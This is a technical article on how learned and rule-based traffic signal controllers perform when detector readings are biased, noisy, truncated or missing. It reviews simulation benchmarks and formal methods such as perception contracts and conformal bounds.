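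The correction depends on the stop-bar counts being reasonably accurate. A shrinking queue can also trigger it when the detectors have missed no cars. If 50 cars arrive in five minutes and 60 leave, the queue shortens by ten and the ratio is 0.83, even though the detectors counted every car. The software would then inflate the following arrivals by 20%. This makes the queue estimate too high, which SURTRAC's designers prefer to an estimate that is too low.

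### Who waits when a queue is overestimated?

Xie and colleagues argue that overestimates do limited damage. If SURTRAC's estimate is higher than the actual queue, the stop-bar detectors soon show that the queue has cleared, and the estimate returns to zero. The intersection wastes about 4 seconds of green, and the predictions it sends to its neighbours carry some uncertainty. An underestimate can leave cars waiting, and the estimates in later cycles will not include them.

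For example, suppose ten cars arrive on a side street in each cycle and each needs 2 seconds of green. If the estimate is 13 cars, the side street keeps its green for 4 seconds after the last car has left. Twenty drivers waiting on the main road lose 4 seconds each, or 80 seconds in total. The reset removes the error.

If the estimate is 7 instead, the green lasts 14 seconds rather than 20, and three side-street drivers have to wait through another red. That adds perhaps 70 seconds each, or 210 in total. The drivers on the main road each save 6 seconds, or 120 in total, so the net loss in this first cycle is 90 seconds. That is hardly worse than the overestimate, but the missed cars accumulate over later cycles. The formula added seven cars and subtracted seven, so the estimate is zero although three cars remain. If the detector keeps counting only seven of every ten cars, six are left after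 the second cycle and nine after the third.

So an overestimate delays drivers on the other approaches, while an underestimate delays drivers on the approach being measured. The delay from an overestimate is small only if something removes the error each time. The 4 seconds in the example are also 4.4% of a 90-second cycle, which matters more when the main road needs all of its green time.

Without a reset, an overestimate can cause unnecessary delay. Suppose a controller always serves the longer queue, and its estimate for the side street stays five cars too high. If four cars are waiting on the main road and none on the side street, the controller gives the green to the empty street. The Federal Highway Administration's handbook describes an extreme case. When a loop fails without placing a call, technicians commonly set its phase to "maximum recall", which gives that phase its longest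 green in every cycle, as if cars were always arriving. This can increase delay at the intersection by 50% or more.

Chen and colleagues cite a second study in which moderate overestimation significantly improved adaptive control. That study and SURTRAC's results reasonably support preferring a small overestimate in a controller that converts the estimated queue into seconds of green and checks when the queue has cleared. They do not support permanently overestimating the queue on one approach.

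### Does a learned policy tolerate the bias?

A policy trained on exact queues may not respond to an overestimate in the way SURTRAC does. SURTRAC calculates a longer clearing time for a longer estimated queue because its designers wrote that relationship into the algorithm. A neural network may have learned a less regular relationship. Chen and colleagues mention work on policies whose response can only rise or only fall as a given input increases, but ordinary training does not guarantee this.

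Suppose the side-street entry is always two cars too high and never resets. In training, the entry fell to zero as the street emptied, and the policy learned to switch the green at about that point. With the error, the entry never falls below two. The policy may hold the green for two cars that do not exist, possibly until a separate safety rule ends the phase. Or it may switch anyway, if it relies more on how long the green has lasted. We cannot tell which will happen from the training results alone.

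Published tests address related questions but do not settle this one. Chen and colleagues describe a policy whose developers added random errors to the queue lengths during training, then tested it in simulations where trucks inflated the vehicle counts. Because that policy was trained with errors, its results are weak evidence about one trained on exact queues. Al Rafi and colleagues tested random noise and failed sensors in simulation, but random errors partly cancel over successive decisions, whereas a steady bias shifts every decision in the same direction. Amini and colleagues leave a similar question open for max-pressure control, a rule-based method that also relies on queue lengths.

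Developers can avoid much of the problem by training the policy on estimated queues. The simulator would need virtual detectors in the same positions as the real ones, with similar error rates in each lane, by day and by night. It would then compute the queue from their readings, using the field software's counting formula, resets and corrections. The reward can still use the simulator's exact queue, so drivers the detectors miss count as much as everyone else.

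## What a changed mapping does to a trained controller

A neural network's response to wrong readings is hard to predict, so researchers have to change a trained controller's readings and measure the effect on traffic. Most early researchers instead trained each agent on a poorer state from the start. Their results show whether an agent can learn to control traffic well from a poor state, but not what happens when the state changes after training.

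### Earlier experiments on coarse and noisy states

*Evaluating reinforcement learning state representations for adaptive traffic signal control* (Genders and Razavi, 2018) found that occupancy and average speed gave almost the same performance in simulation as the position and speed of each vehicle, and concluded that loop detectors might be enough for a learned controller. However, *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* (Ducrocq and Farhi, 2021) cites earlier work that measured a significant gain from data on individual vehicles.

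Genders and Razavi did not test whether a policy trained on vehicle positions would still work if an installer connected it to loops.

Alegre and colleagues also let their agents learn from the reduced states they were testing. They concluded that poor sensing harmed performance more than changes in traffic did. But the change in traffic was fairly mild, because the same number of vehicles entered the network before and after it.

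Ducrocq and Farhi designed an agent for streets where only some cars transmit their position. Its state includes only these connected cars in both training and deployment, but its reward in the simulator covers every car. The mapping stays consistent as long as the share of connected cars is similar to the share in training.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Tan, Sharma and Sarkar came closer to the installer's problem by testing trained agents at noise levels that differed from those in training. At a simulated intersection, they added a random whole number to each queue length and replaced any negative result with zero. At noise level 5, nearly all the errors lie between −5 and 5. They trained one agent on exact queue lengths and another at noise level 5. The table gives the agents' average rewards when the state contained only queue lengths and the current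 phase. Values closer to zero are better.

| Noise level in the test | Agent trained on exact queues | Agent trained at noise level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.4 | −6.9 |
| 1 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| 2 | −5.0 | −4.7 |
| 5 | −8.3 | −3.7 |
| 10 | −9.2 | −3.5 |

Training with noise helped a great deal when the readings were noisy, but with exact readings the penalty was almost three times as large. This is likely because the noise changed what the readings meant. Negative results were set to zero, so in training an empty lane often produced a reading of 1 or 2 but never a negative one. The agent could learn that a small number may well mean an empty lane, and an accurate detector would then change the mapping it had learned.

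Tan and colleagues also tested agents with additional inputs. Adding the number of recent loop actuations reduced the exact-trained agent's penalty at noise level 10 from 9.2 to 5.6. Adding both actuations and average speeds raised the penalty to 13.4, so extra inputs do not reliably protect against bad ones.

### Changing only the sensors

Al Rafi and colleagues built their benchmark, Sim2Signal, to measure how a policy behaves under conditions absent from its training. It contains ten road networks from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each city has a single intersection and a larger network with up to 16 signals.

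The controllers train in one simulator, CityFlow, and then run in another, SUMO, which represents real traffic. *LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) describes the software library that connects both simulators to the controllers. Vehicles behave differently in the two simulators. For instance, they sometimes slow down at random as they approach a signal in SUMO, but not in CityFlow. Al Rafi and colleagues therefore adjusted the vehicle settings until a trained controller produced similar travel times in both. The remaining differences range from 0.3 to 19 seconds, so if travel times change by much more than that after a further alteration, the change must come mainly from that alteration.

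For the sensing tests, they altered only the readings in SUMO, in one of three ways:

- The detectors count only the vehicles within 100, 50, 20 or 10 metres of the stop line.
- Each reading has a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3, 5, 10 or 20.
- Each lane's detector fails with a probability of 5%, 20%, 50% or 70%, and a failed detector reports zero for the whole hour.

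The main controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each possible phase and picks the phase with the highest value. According to Mei and colleagues, its state in LibSignal is the number of vehicles in each lane and the current phase. The results below are for direct transfer, where the policy runs exactly as trained.

### Travel times with shorter zones

The table shows average travel times in seconds for six of the ten networks. The first four are single intersections. The fixed-time controller gives each phase 30 seconds and uses no detectors, so the zone length cannot affect it.

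| Network | Normal sensing | 100 m | 50 m | 20 m | 10 m | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe 1x1 | 151 | 179 | 189 | 665 | 900 | 198 |
| Bullhead 1 | 127 | 2,333 | 2,336 | 2,330 | 2,491 | 183 |
| Ingolstadt 1 | 36 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 38 | 54 |
| Hangzhou 1x1 | 114 | 118 | 176 | 248 | 649 | 277 |
| Cologne 3 | 71 | 451 | 490 | 494 | 152 | 169 |
| Bullhead 3 | 145 | 1,349 | 2,076 | 386 | 1,646 | 194 |

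At Tempe 1x1, the controller lost some of its advantage with zones of 100 and 50 metres but still did better than fixed timing. With a 20-metre zone, the average journey took more than three times as long as under fixed timing. Across all ten networks and four zone lengths, the DQN controller did worse in 26 of 40 tests than fixed timing, which needs no detectors.

Ingolstadt 1 barely changed because its traffic is light. The average queue is only one or two vehicles, so even a 10-metre zone usually covers what matters.

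Bullhead 1 jammed even with the longest zone, although its normal queues would fit inside that zone. In the same test, another learned controller, PressLight, served 1,373 vehicles in an hour, with an average travel time of 131 seconds and an average queue of five vehicles. That means about 50 vehicles are on the roads at any moment (1,373 × 131 / 3,600), and roughly 45 of them are moving. In training, the DQN controller's counts included moving vehicles along the whole lane. At the simulated top speed of 13.4 metres per second, a vehicle that doesn't stop covers the last 100 metres in 7.5 seconds, so the shortened zone misses it for most of its approach, and the readings resemble those from a much emptier junction.

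### How a signal could get stuck

The signal probably got stuck on one phase, which would help explain why only 81 vehicles got through Bullhead 1 in an hour. Low readings alone do not explain this. Suppose a little-used left turn has a green light while the other lanes fill up. In training, the counts in those lanes would keep rising until the policy switched. With a 100-metre zone, each lane's count stops at about 13, so a policy that switches only at 20 would never switch.

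The state does not include how long the phase has lasted, so once the readings stop changing, the policy requests the same phase at every decision. Al Rafi and colleagues enforce maximum green times only in a separate set of tests, so nothing else would end the green.

Two patterns in their results support this explanation. The first is that adding noise and detector failures to a short zone gave shorter travel times than the zone limit alone in 21 of 40 comparisons. On Bullhead 1, adding a small amount of noise and a 5% failure rate to the 100-metre limit cut the average travel time from 2,333 to 398 seconds. On Cologne 3, the same additions cut it from 451 to 88 seconds. Noise changes the readings from one decision to the next, which could free a stuck signal. Similarly, in the two-state example by Singh and colleagues, random choices did better than a fixed rule that had to repeat one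 action forever.

In the second pattern, several controllers with different training and different sensor faults produced exactly the same result at Ingolstadt 1. Each served 1,138 vehicles, about two-thirds of the usual number, with an average travel time of 158 seconds. The match suggests that these controllers had stopped responding to their detectors. Neither pattern proves that signals got stuck, because the published tables do not list the phases each controller chose.

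If signals did get stuck, that would also explain why harm does not always grow as zones shrink. Cologne 3 had an average travel time of 490 seconds with 50-metre zones but 152 seconds with 10-metre zones. A full 50-metre zone holds about seven cars per lane, while a full 10-metre zone holds one or two. Whether the policy switches the signal at those values depends on details of its training, so there is no reason to expect results to change steadily with zone length. An installer therefore cannot assume that lengthening a zone part of the way to its training length, such as from 50 to 100 metres, would reduce the harm.

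### Lost information and changed meaning

The same tests included a rule-based controller, MaxPressure, which helps show whether the short zones removed information needed to control the junction or only changed what the numbers mean. MaxPressure gives the green to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. It is not trained, so its inputs have no learned meaning that could change.

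With each of the four zone lengths, MaxPressure's average travel time was 149 seconds at Tempe 1x1 and 122 or 123 seconds at Bullhead 1. Even the shortest zones therefore supplied enough information to run both junctions well. The DQN controller's mapping was still sufficient, or close to it, but no longer consistent with the one used in training.

At Hangzhou 1x1, by contrast, MaxPressure's travel time rose from 107 seconds with 100-metre zones to 442 with 10-metre zones. None of the six correction methods that Al Rafi and colleagues tried brought the DQN controller below 389 seconds with the shortest zones. Those zones appear to leave out information needed to control the junction.

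MaxPressure is not always a safe fallback. With a 5% failure rate, its average travel time on Cologne 3 was 1,257 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for the DQN controller.

Two learned policies can respond very differently to the same change. In LibSignal, PressLight receives the same lane counts and phase as the DQN controller, but its reward is based on pressure rather than the number of waiting vehicles. With normal sensing at Bullhead 1, the two controllers were nearly equal, at 129 and 127 seconds. With 100-metre zones, PressLight took 131 seconds and the DQN controller 2,333. The ranking reversed on Bullhead 3 with the lowest noise level, where PressLight took 2,208 seconds and the DQN controller 246.

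A test of one policy therefore does not cover another, even at the same junction with the same inputs.

### Noisy and failed detectors

Relative to the training simulator, the DQN controller's median increase in travel time is about 320 seconds for short zones, 100 for noise and 70 for failed detectors. These medians depend on the severities Al Rafi and colleagues chose, so they cannot be used to rank the faults an installer will meet at a given site.

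The failure rates are plausible. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported no data. They describe their 50% and 70% settings as stress tests.

Which detectors fail seems to matter as much as how many. On Cologne 3, the DQN controller's average travel time was 144 seconds with a 5% failure rate but 82 seconds with 20%. A failed detector on a busy turning lane can do more harm than several on quiet lanes. The failures came from a single random draw, so the tests cover few combinations of failed detectors. At four of the five single intersections, the results for 5% and 20% are identical in every published measure. The same detectors probably failed in both tests, which would make them effectively the same test.

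### Does robust training make checking unnecessary?

The idea behind domain randomization is that a policy trained under a wide enough range of sensor conditions might work with whatever detectors a city has. In each training episode, Al Rafi and colleagues drew a new zone length between 1 and 100 metres, a noise level between 1.5 and 5, and a failure rate between 10% and 30%.

At Tempe 1x1 with 10-metre zones, domain randomization reduced the average travel time from 900 to 160 seconds, close to the normal 151. At Bullhead 1 with 100-metre zones, it reduced the time from 2,333 to 139 seconds. But at Ingolstadt 1, where direct transfer with 100-metre zones had worked well, it increased the time from 36 to 154 seconds and reduced the number of vehicles served from 1,703 to 1,146.

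Domain randomization did better than direct transfer in 28 of the 40 tests with short zones and worse in the other 12. It did worse with every zone length at Ingolstadt 1 and on the larger Ingolstadt network.

Domain randomization adds some aliasing of its own. A lane reading of 2 means two cars if the zone is 100 metres long, but could mean two cars or fifteen if it is 10 metres long. The policy receives no information about which zone produced the reading, so training favours an action that works reasonably well over the whole mixture. At a site with long zones and light traffic, a policy trained only for those conditions could do better. Developers could reduce the aliasing by including the zone length in the state, but then somebody would have to find out the zone length at the site.

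Aliasing may not be the only reason for the poor results at Ingolstadt 1. With 10-metre zones, the reported average of 91 seconds came from five training checkpoints with a standard deviation of 58 seconds, so some checkpoints performed far better than others. Training may not have converged within the benchmark's limit of 300 episodes.

Randomization also covers only the faults that developers include, over the ranges they choose. With a 70% failure rate, well outside the training range, the randomized policy took 406 seconds at Cologne 1, while direct transfer took 93. The training faults did not include swapped lanes, constant overcounts or late reports. Robust training can allow wider tolerances when an installer checks a site's detectors, but the installer still has to confirm that the detectors fall within the trained range and that the randomized policy is better than the ordinary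 one under those conditions.

### Estimating the true reading

Reconstruction had the lowest median loss of the corrections in the sensing tests. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Al Rafi and colleagues trained theirs to approximate the original readings from randomly corrupted ones. The policy then receives the estimated vehicle counts instead of the corrupted ones.

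Such an estimate is possible because traffic readings are related. If the reading is 25 vehicles for one lane but 3 and 4 for the lanes beside it, the error is probably large and positive, and the network can learn to lower the reading. Adding the autoencoder to f brings the field mapping closer to the training mapping.

Four other methods give the policy the compressed version, called a latent code, rather than the rebuilt counts. They are designed to keep this code much the same when the sensors change. All the methods start from the same trained policy, and reconstruction probably has an advantage because its output still consists of vehicle counts, so most of what the policy has learned still applies. A latent code isn't expressed in vehicle counts, so the policy has to learn its inputs again. Al Rafi and colleagues conclude more generally from all their tests that the methods that recovered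 most tended to estimate whatever had changed, rather than make the policy insensitive to it.

At Bullhead 1, reconstruction brought travel times back to between 127 and 131 seconds with all four zone lengths. It improved on direct transfer in 32 of the 40 zone tests. Its failures mostly fit the limits described earlier. When a 10-metre zone is full, the autoencoder can at best estimate a typical queue from the other lanes. At Hangzhou 1x1 with 20-metre zones, reconstruction increased the average travel time from 248 to 378 seconds. At Tempe 1x1 with 10-metre zones, it reduced the time from 900 to 307 seconds, but this was still much worse than domain randomization.

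Failed detectors were the hardest case for every method. In 17 of the 40 failure tests with the DQN controller, all six methods did worse than making no correction. A failed detector outputs zero, which is also an ordinary reading, so a network that receives only the current values has little evidence of a failure.

### Favourable conditions and single runs

The comparison above favours the correction methods. For each of them, Al Rafi and colleagues evaluated up to 100 versions of the policy in the deployment simulator and reported the average of the best five, whereas each direct-transfer result comes from a single evaluation. Choosing the best five on a real street would mean testing dozens of policies on drivers first. Al Rafi and colleagues call the rule deliberately generous and argue that any harm that appears under it would also appear under a stricter one. That argument is sound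 for the failures, but the rule probably overstates the successes.

Every result comes from one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. SUMO is deterministic in these tests, so evaluating a released policy again gives the same travel time, but this does not show how much the results would vary if the policy were trained again. The published standard deviations describe the spread between checkpoints of one training run. Given how differently the DQN controller and PressLight behaved at Bullhead 1, another DQN policy might well cope with 100-metre zones there. The evidence that changed readings can ruin a trained controller is much stronger than the evidence for any single entry in the table.

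The simulated street also lacks protections that many real signals have. A maximum green time, or a logic unit like the one in Lemgo, would limit how long a signal could stay stuck, so the travel time of 2,333 seconds is not a forecast for Bullhead City. But the simulated faults are also simpler than real ones. The simulated noise averages zero before any negative readings are removed, while real detectors often err in one direction. Lanes also fail independently in the simulation, while one broken data link on a real street can cut off the data from a whole approach.

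Some of the same researchers have built a test bed that is closer to a real street. *Reproducible and Low-cost Sim-to-Real Environment for Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale model of an urban road, 14 feet (4.3 m) on each side, with cameras and actual signal controllers. An indoor positioning system records the vehicles' true positions independently of the cameras.

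### Queues measured through broken detectors

The failure tests also show that the recorded average queue can be a misleading measure of a controller's performance. At Cologne 1 with a 70% failure rate, five of the six correction methods served exactly 1,001 vehicles in the hour, about half the usual number. Average travel times were between 371 and 457 seconds, compared with a normal 55. The recorded average queue was zero in all five cases, but with about a thousand vehicles unserved, there must have been a queue that the measurement missed.

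The obvious explanation is that the software measured the queues through the failed detectors. This can be checked on Bullhead 1, where the DQN controller produced the same jam at failure rates of 50% and 70%, with an average travel time of 2,499 seconds and 53 vehicles served in both cases. The true queues should therefore have been practically the same, but the recorded averages were 251 and 163 vehicles. In a very similar jam with 10-metre zones and no failed detectors, the recorded queue was 470. The two lower figures are 53% and 35% of that, close to the 50% and 30% of detectors expected to be still working.

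The noise tests point the same way. If a true value is near zero, and the software adds random noise with standard deviation σ and replaces negative results with zero, the average reading is about

σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

For the four noise levels, this gives 1.2, 2, 4 and 8. At Tempe 1x1 with reconstruction, the recorded delays were 1.4, 2.2, 4.2 and 8.3, and the recorded queue rose from 29 to 159 vehicles. Average travel time stayed between 158 and 160 seconds over the same tests, so traffic had hardly changed and the increases came from noise in the measurements.

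LibSignal's design makes it easy to do this by accident. Mei and colleagues explain that a single module, the Generator, supplies the agent's state, its reward, and the queue and delay figures used in evaluation. A fault inserted there can affect all of them. If the reward was also computed from the failed detectors' data while the correction methods were training, it would have left out the queues in those lanes, as in the earlier Lemgo example. That might help explain why so many of the corrected controllers left half the traffic at Cologne 1 unserved.

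The error can reverse a comparison. At Cologne 1 with a 70% failure rate, direct transfer served 1,843 vehicles in an average of 93 seconds, with a recorded queue of two. Reconstruction served 1,001 vehicles in an average of 457 seconds, with a recorded queue of zero. Ranking the two by queue length would favor reconstruction, which left half the traffic waiting. Al Rafi and colleagues base their main conclusions on travel time, so those conclusions stand, but their remark that queues and travel time rank the methods in the same order does not hold here.

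Mei and colleagues recommend that researchers always report travel time, partly because queue figures depend on how the software defines a queued vehicle. Faulty detectors are another reason. In a simulator, developers can take travel times and the number of vehicles served directly from the record of each simulated trip, even if they alter the agent's readings. On a street, they need a measurement that doesn't depend on the controller's detectors.

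## Bounding the error between the true state and the reported one

Simulations show how a controller performs only at the zone lengths and error rates tested. A proof could establish that, as long as detector errors stay within a stated limit, the junction never reaches a situation that engineers have ruled out, such as a queue long enough to block the junction behind it. The proof would cover every error within that limit, including combinations that nobody tested. It could not establish that the readings are exact, because real detectors always make some errors.

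### The two conditions of a perception contract

A perception contract states such a limit. It is a function M that assigns to each true situation s a set M(s) of permitted readings. Let R be a set of acceptable situations, chosen so that in each of them some action keeps the system inside R. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract by two conditions:

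- Conformance: for every s in R, and in all the weather and light that the contract covers, the reading f(h_c(s)) lies in M(s).
- Correctness: for every s in R and every reading x in M(s), the controller's action for x leads to another situation in R.

If the system starts in R, the first reading is in M(s) by conformance, so the next situation is in R by correctness. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never leaves R.

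For a car following another car, M(s) might contain every distance reading within 3 metres of the true distance. If the controller brakes at a reading of 20 metres, it starts braking at a true distance of 17 metres at the latest. The sensor team has to show that the readings stay within 3 metres of the true distance, which requires no knowledge of the brakes. The control analyst has to show that 17 metres is enough to stop, which requires no camera images. If the owner changes the camera, only the sensor team has to repeat its work, provided the new camera meets the same limit. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) connects this line of work to assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove each part of a system correct on the assumption that the other parts meet stated terms.

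The hard part is choosing M. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes two useless extremes. If M(s) contains only the reading that the real equipment produces, the analyst still has to reason about the camera and its neural network. If M(s) contains every possible reading, conformance is automatic, but the controller has to be safe whatever it reads. The paper presents a way to search for an M between these extremes, starting from a proof that the controller is safe with perfect readings.

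A contract can also limit missing data. Li and colleagues found sensing assumptions underspecified across the field, but they single out one safety proof that makes its assumption explicit. The proof holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An installer could check this kind of condition against a detector log.

### Using the contract in reverse

On the road, a controller has the reading x but not the true situation s. Miao and colleagues therefore use the inverse of the contract, which lists every true state compatible with a reading:

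M⁻¹(x) = all s for which x lies in M(s)

They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Two neural networks and a depth camera supply three readings: the car's angle to the lane, its distance from the lane's centre, and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 ended safely with perfect readings, but only the nine in clear weather did with the neural networks. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of rain and fog, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

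To estimate the inverse, the team trained a Bayesian neural network on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states that they recorded during three hours of simulated driving. The network's weights are probability distributions rather than fixed numbers, so repeated queries with the same reading return different states, and the set of these states serves as M⁻¹(x). The correction selects the riskiest state in that set that is still in R, computes the reading a perfect sensor would give there, and passes that reading to the unchanged controller. For example, if the camera reading for the distance to the vehicle ahead is 30 metres and the compatible distances run from 22 to 34, the controller acts on 22.

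The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the nine clear-weather scenarios remained safe. In those 33 scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect readings. In clear weather, where the car needed no correction, it still took 1.0% to 4.6% longer.

In the logs of the 12 failures, there were true states outside the learned set. The safety theorem assumes the set always contains the true state, but on test data it did so only 91.2% of the time. If misses occurred independently at that rate, the chance of ten readings without a miss would be about 40%. Real misses probably cluster in difficult stretches of road, and a single miss need not cause a crash, which would explain why so many scenarios still ended safely.

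The choice of controller mattered too. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same neural networks and the same correction. The guarantee no longer applied because of the gap in the learned set, but whether the car then crashed also depended on how the controller responded and where it had steered the car.

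### A contract belongs to one configuration

In an earlier experiment, described in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) had a real quadcopter find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors within about 5 centimetres of the pad's centre. For each camera estimate, a neural network produced an ellipsoid meant to contain the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid was too large, the quadcopter moved and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, compared with one when the same procedure used a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which amounts to trusting the camera.

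Most of the error came from the camera images lagging behind the system that tracked the quadcopter. Sun and colleagues trained the network with a camera buffer of one frame, and the true position fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of test measurements. They then increased only the buffer, without retraining the network, and the share rose to 2.05% at three frames and 11.05% at five. A traffic engineer who adds a few seconds of delay to a detector could invalidate a contract in the same way, so the contract has to specify the configuration c for which it was established.

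### Statistical guarantees from a calibration sample

Conformal prediction is a way to calculate an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the standard rule. Collect N cases with known true values, calculate the error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − α, take the error in position

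k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound. The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but it does require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. At least 19 cases are necessary for a finite 95% bound.

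A bound on single readings is not enough for a controller that reads its state every second, because a 5% failure rate allows 180 failures an hour. Dividing the 5% among all 3,600 readings in the hour addresses this, but each reading's bound then needs about 72,000 calibration hours to be finite. Treating a whole hour as one case and using its largest error requires only 19 for a finite bound, but a single large error can then set the bound for the entire hour.

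Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the possible states into regions and calculating a separate error bound for each. A traffic team could similarly separate short queues from long ones, since cameras become less accurate with distance. The researchers then use the bounds in reachability analysis, which calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach under those bounds.

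The first test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets had a total size of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose bounds vary with time. Smaller sets are better because a loose set may include unsafe states that the car can never reach. But the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, for a run of only 90 steps. In a second test, on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, the analysis guaranteed a distance of about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the earlier method. Across both tests, the regional bounds held from start to finish in 94.7% to 97.7% of the test runs, close to or above the 95% target.

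These results depend on a known model of the car's motion, a fixed controller, true states for calibration, and calibration images of the same kind as the test images. The network had learned from sharp images, but the calibration runs used blurred ones, so the bounds reflected its larger errors on blurred images. This supports calibrating at the site even if a supplier trained the detector elsewhere.

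### Blocking actions that might be unsafe

A conformal set can also restrict what a controller may do. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a shield that permits an action only if it is acceptably safe in every state in the set. They tested it on a simulated robot standing in for an aircraft that follows a taxiway's centreline. The robot's position and heading were grouped into 15 possible states, and it could go straight, left or right.

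Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway. It also enlarged the sets of possible states, so the robot more often got stuck with no permitted action. At 95%, the shielded robot completed its run more often than one whose shield assumed perfect perception, but at the higher levels it did worse because it got stuck so often. Getting stuck is a bigger problem for a traffic signal than for a robot that can stop and call for help, because queues build when the signal serves neither street.

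Scarbro and colleagues calibrated with images from random positions on the taxiway, but a controlled robot visits some positions far more often than others. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded robot and repeating the calibration, but they leave a guarantee for the complete system to future work.

### When the bound changes the controller

The problem is more general. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) describe a circular dependence in which the bound determines the controller, the controller determines which situations arise, and those situations determine the errors used to compute the bound. They study errors in a model of motion rather than in sensors, but the same circular dependence can occur with detectors.

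In the counterexample, a push moves the true system in the opposite direction from what the model predicts. Under the calibration controller, the system always stays safe, and the measured errors give a bound r. A new controller then uses r as a safety margin, which makes it push with a strength of at least r at the edge of the safe region. The true error there is at least 2r, and the push drives the system out of the safe region.

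A team might calibrate a junction's camera under the old signal plan, when queues rarely exceed six cars and all fit in the zone. If the learned controller then lets a queue reach ten, the camera misses four cars, an error that never appeared in the calibration data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by changing the controller in small steps, limiting how much the error can grow at each step, and recalibrating with data from the current controller.

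Outside conditions can change too, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density and road visibility among the changes that can invalidate a guarantee. Some conformal methods adjust for this by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that this requires knowing how the old and new data differ, which is hard to estimate when each case contains many numbers. Calibration data from a dry summer would therefore be a poor basis for a guarantee in winter fog.

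### Calculating every image a camera could produce

An analyst could check conformance without a sample by calculating all the images that a range of true states might produce. Many verification methods instead limit how much each pixel may change. This works for small disturbances, but turning a camera slightly can change every pixel. A limit wide enough to allow that would barely constrain the image.

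*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) models how the system's state changes the position of objects in the image. In Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms, the joint angles determine how each arm's image rotates and shifts. For a range of angles, the method calculates the highest and lowest value each pixel could take. It then passes these limits through the neural network to bound the action, and through the equations of motion to bound the next state. Repeating the calculation extends the bounds further into the future.

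The method produced useful bounds for several steps in three standard simulated tasks, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images took between 4 and 26 seconds. The bounds are sound, meaning they include every reachable state, but they loosened with every step and tended to be looser for larger images.

This soundness applies to images the simulator draws. Estornell and colleagues assume they know the equations of motion and can divide the scene into separate objects, and they acknowledge that real scenes would need further guarantees. A camera at a junction records dozens of vehicles of unknown shape, along with shadows, headlights and trucks that hide the cars behind them, and nobody has an exact formula for that image.

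### A zone that holds three cars

A simple traffic example shows what a contract can and cannot do. Two streets cross, and each has a detection zone with room for three cars. The software never reports more than three, and its count may be one too high or one too low. Twelve waiting cars on either street would block the junction behind it, so R contains every situation in which both queues are eleven or shorter. For each street, the contract is:

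| True queue | Permitted readings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 or more | 2, 3 |

Any detector that miscounts the cars in its zone by at most one satisfies conformance. Correctness fails for a controller that acts only on the current reading, because the table allows a reading of three for any queue of two or more. If both streets read three, the true queues could be 11 and 2, or 2 and 11. Suppose one more car may join either queue before the next decision. The street with 11 cars then needs the green immediately, but the controller makes the same choice in both cases, so in one of them a queue can reach twelve.

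This is aliasing, and no other choice of M avoids it. Removing the reading of three from either situation would break conformance, because the detector can produce that reading in both. The argument depends on the conflict between the streets, since a controller with only one street to serve could keep its light green.

The correction by Miao and colleagues would not help, because the longest compatible queue within R is eleven on both streets, which gives no reason to prefer either. Their theorem also requires a ranking of situations by risk, in which any action that is safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one. Hard braking roughly fits this description when the only danger is the car ahead. At a junction, a green for one street is a red for the other, so no such ranking can include both 11-and-2 and 2-and-11. A shield like the one Scarbro and colleagues built would forbid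 both greens.

A longer zone does help. If it holds 12 cars and the count is still off by at most one, a queue of 11 is reported as at least 10 and a queue of 2 as at most 3, so the controller can identify which street is in danger. The junction must still have enough green time for both streets.

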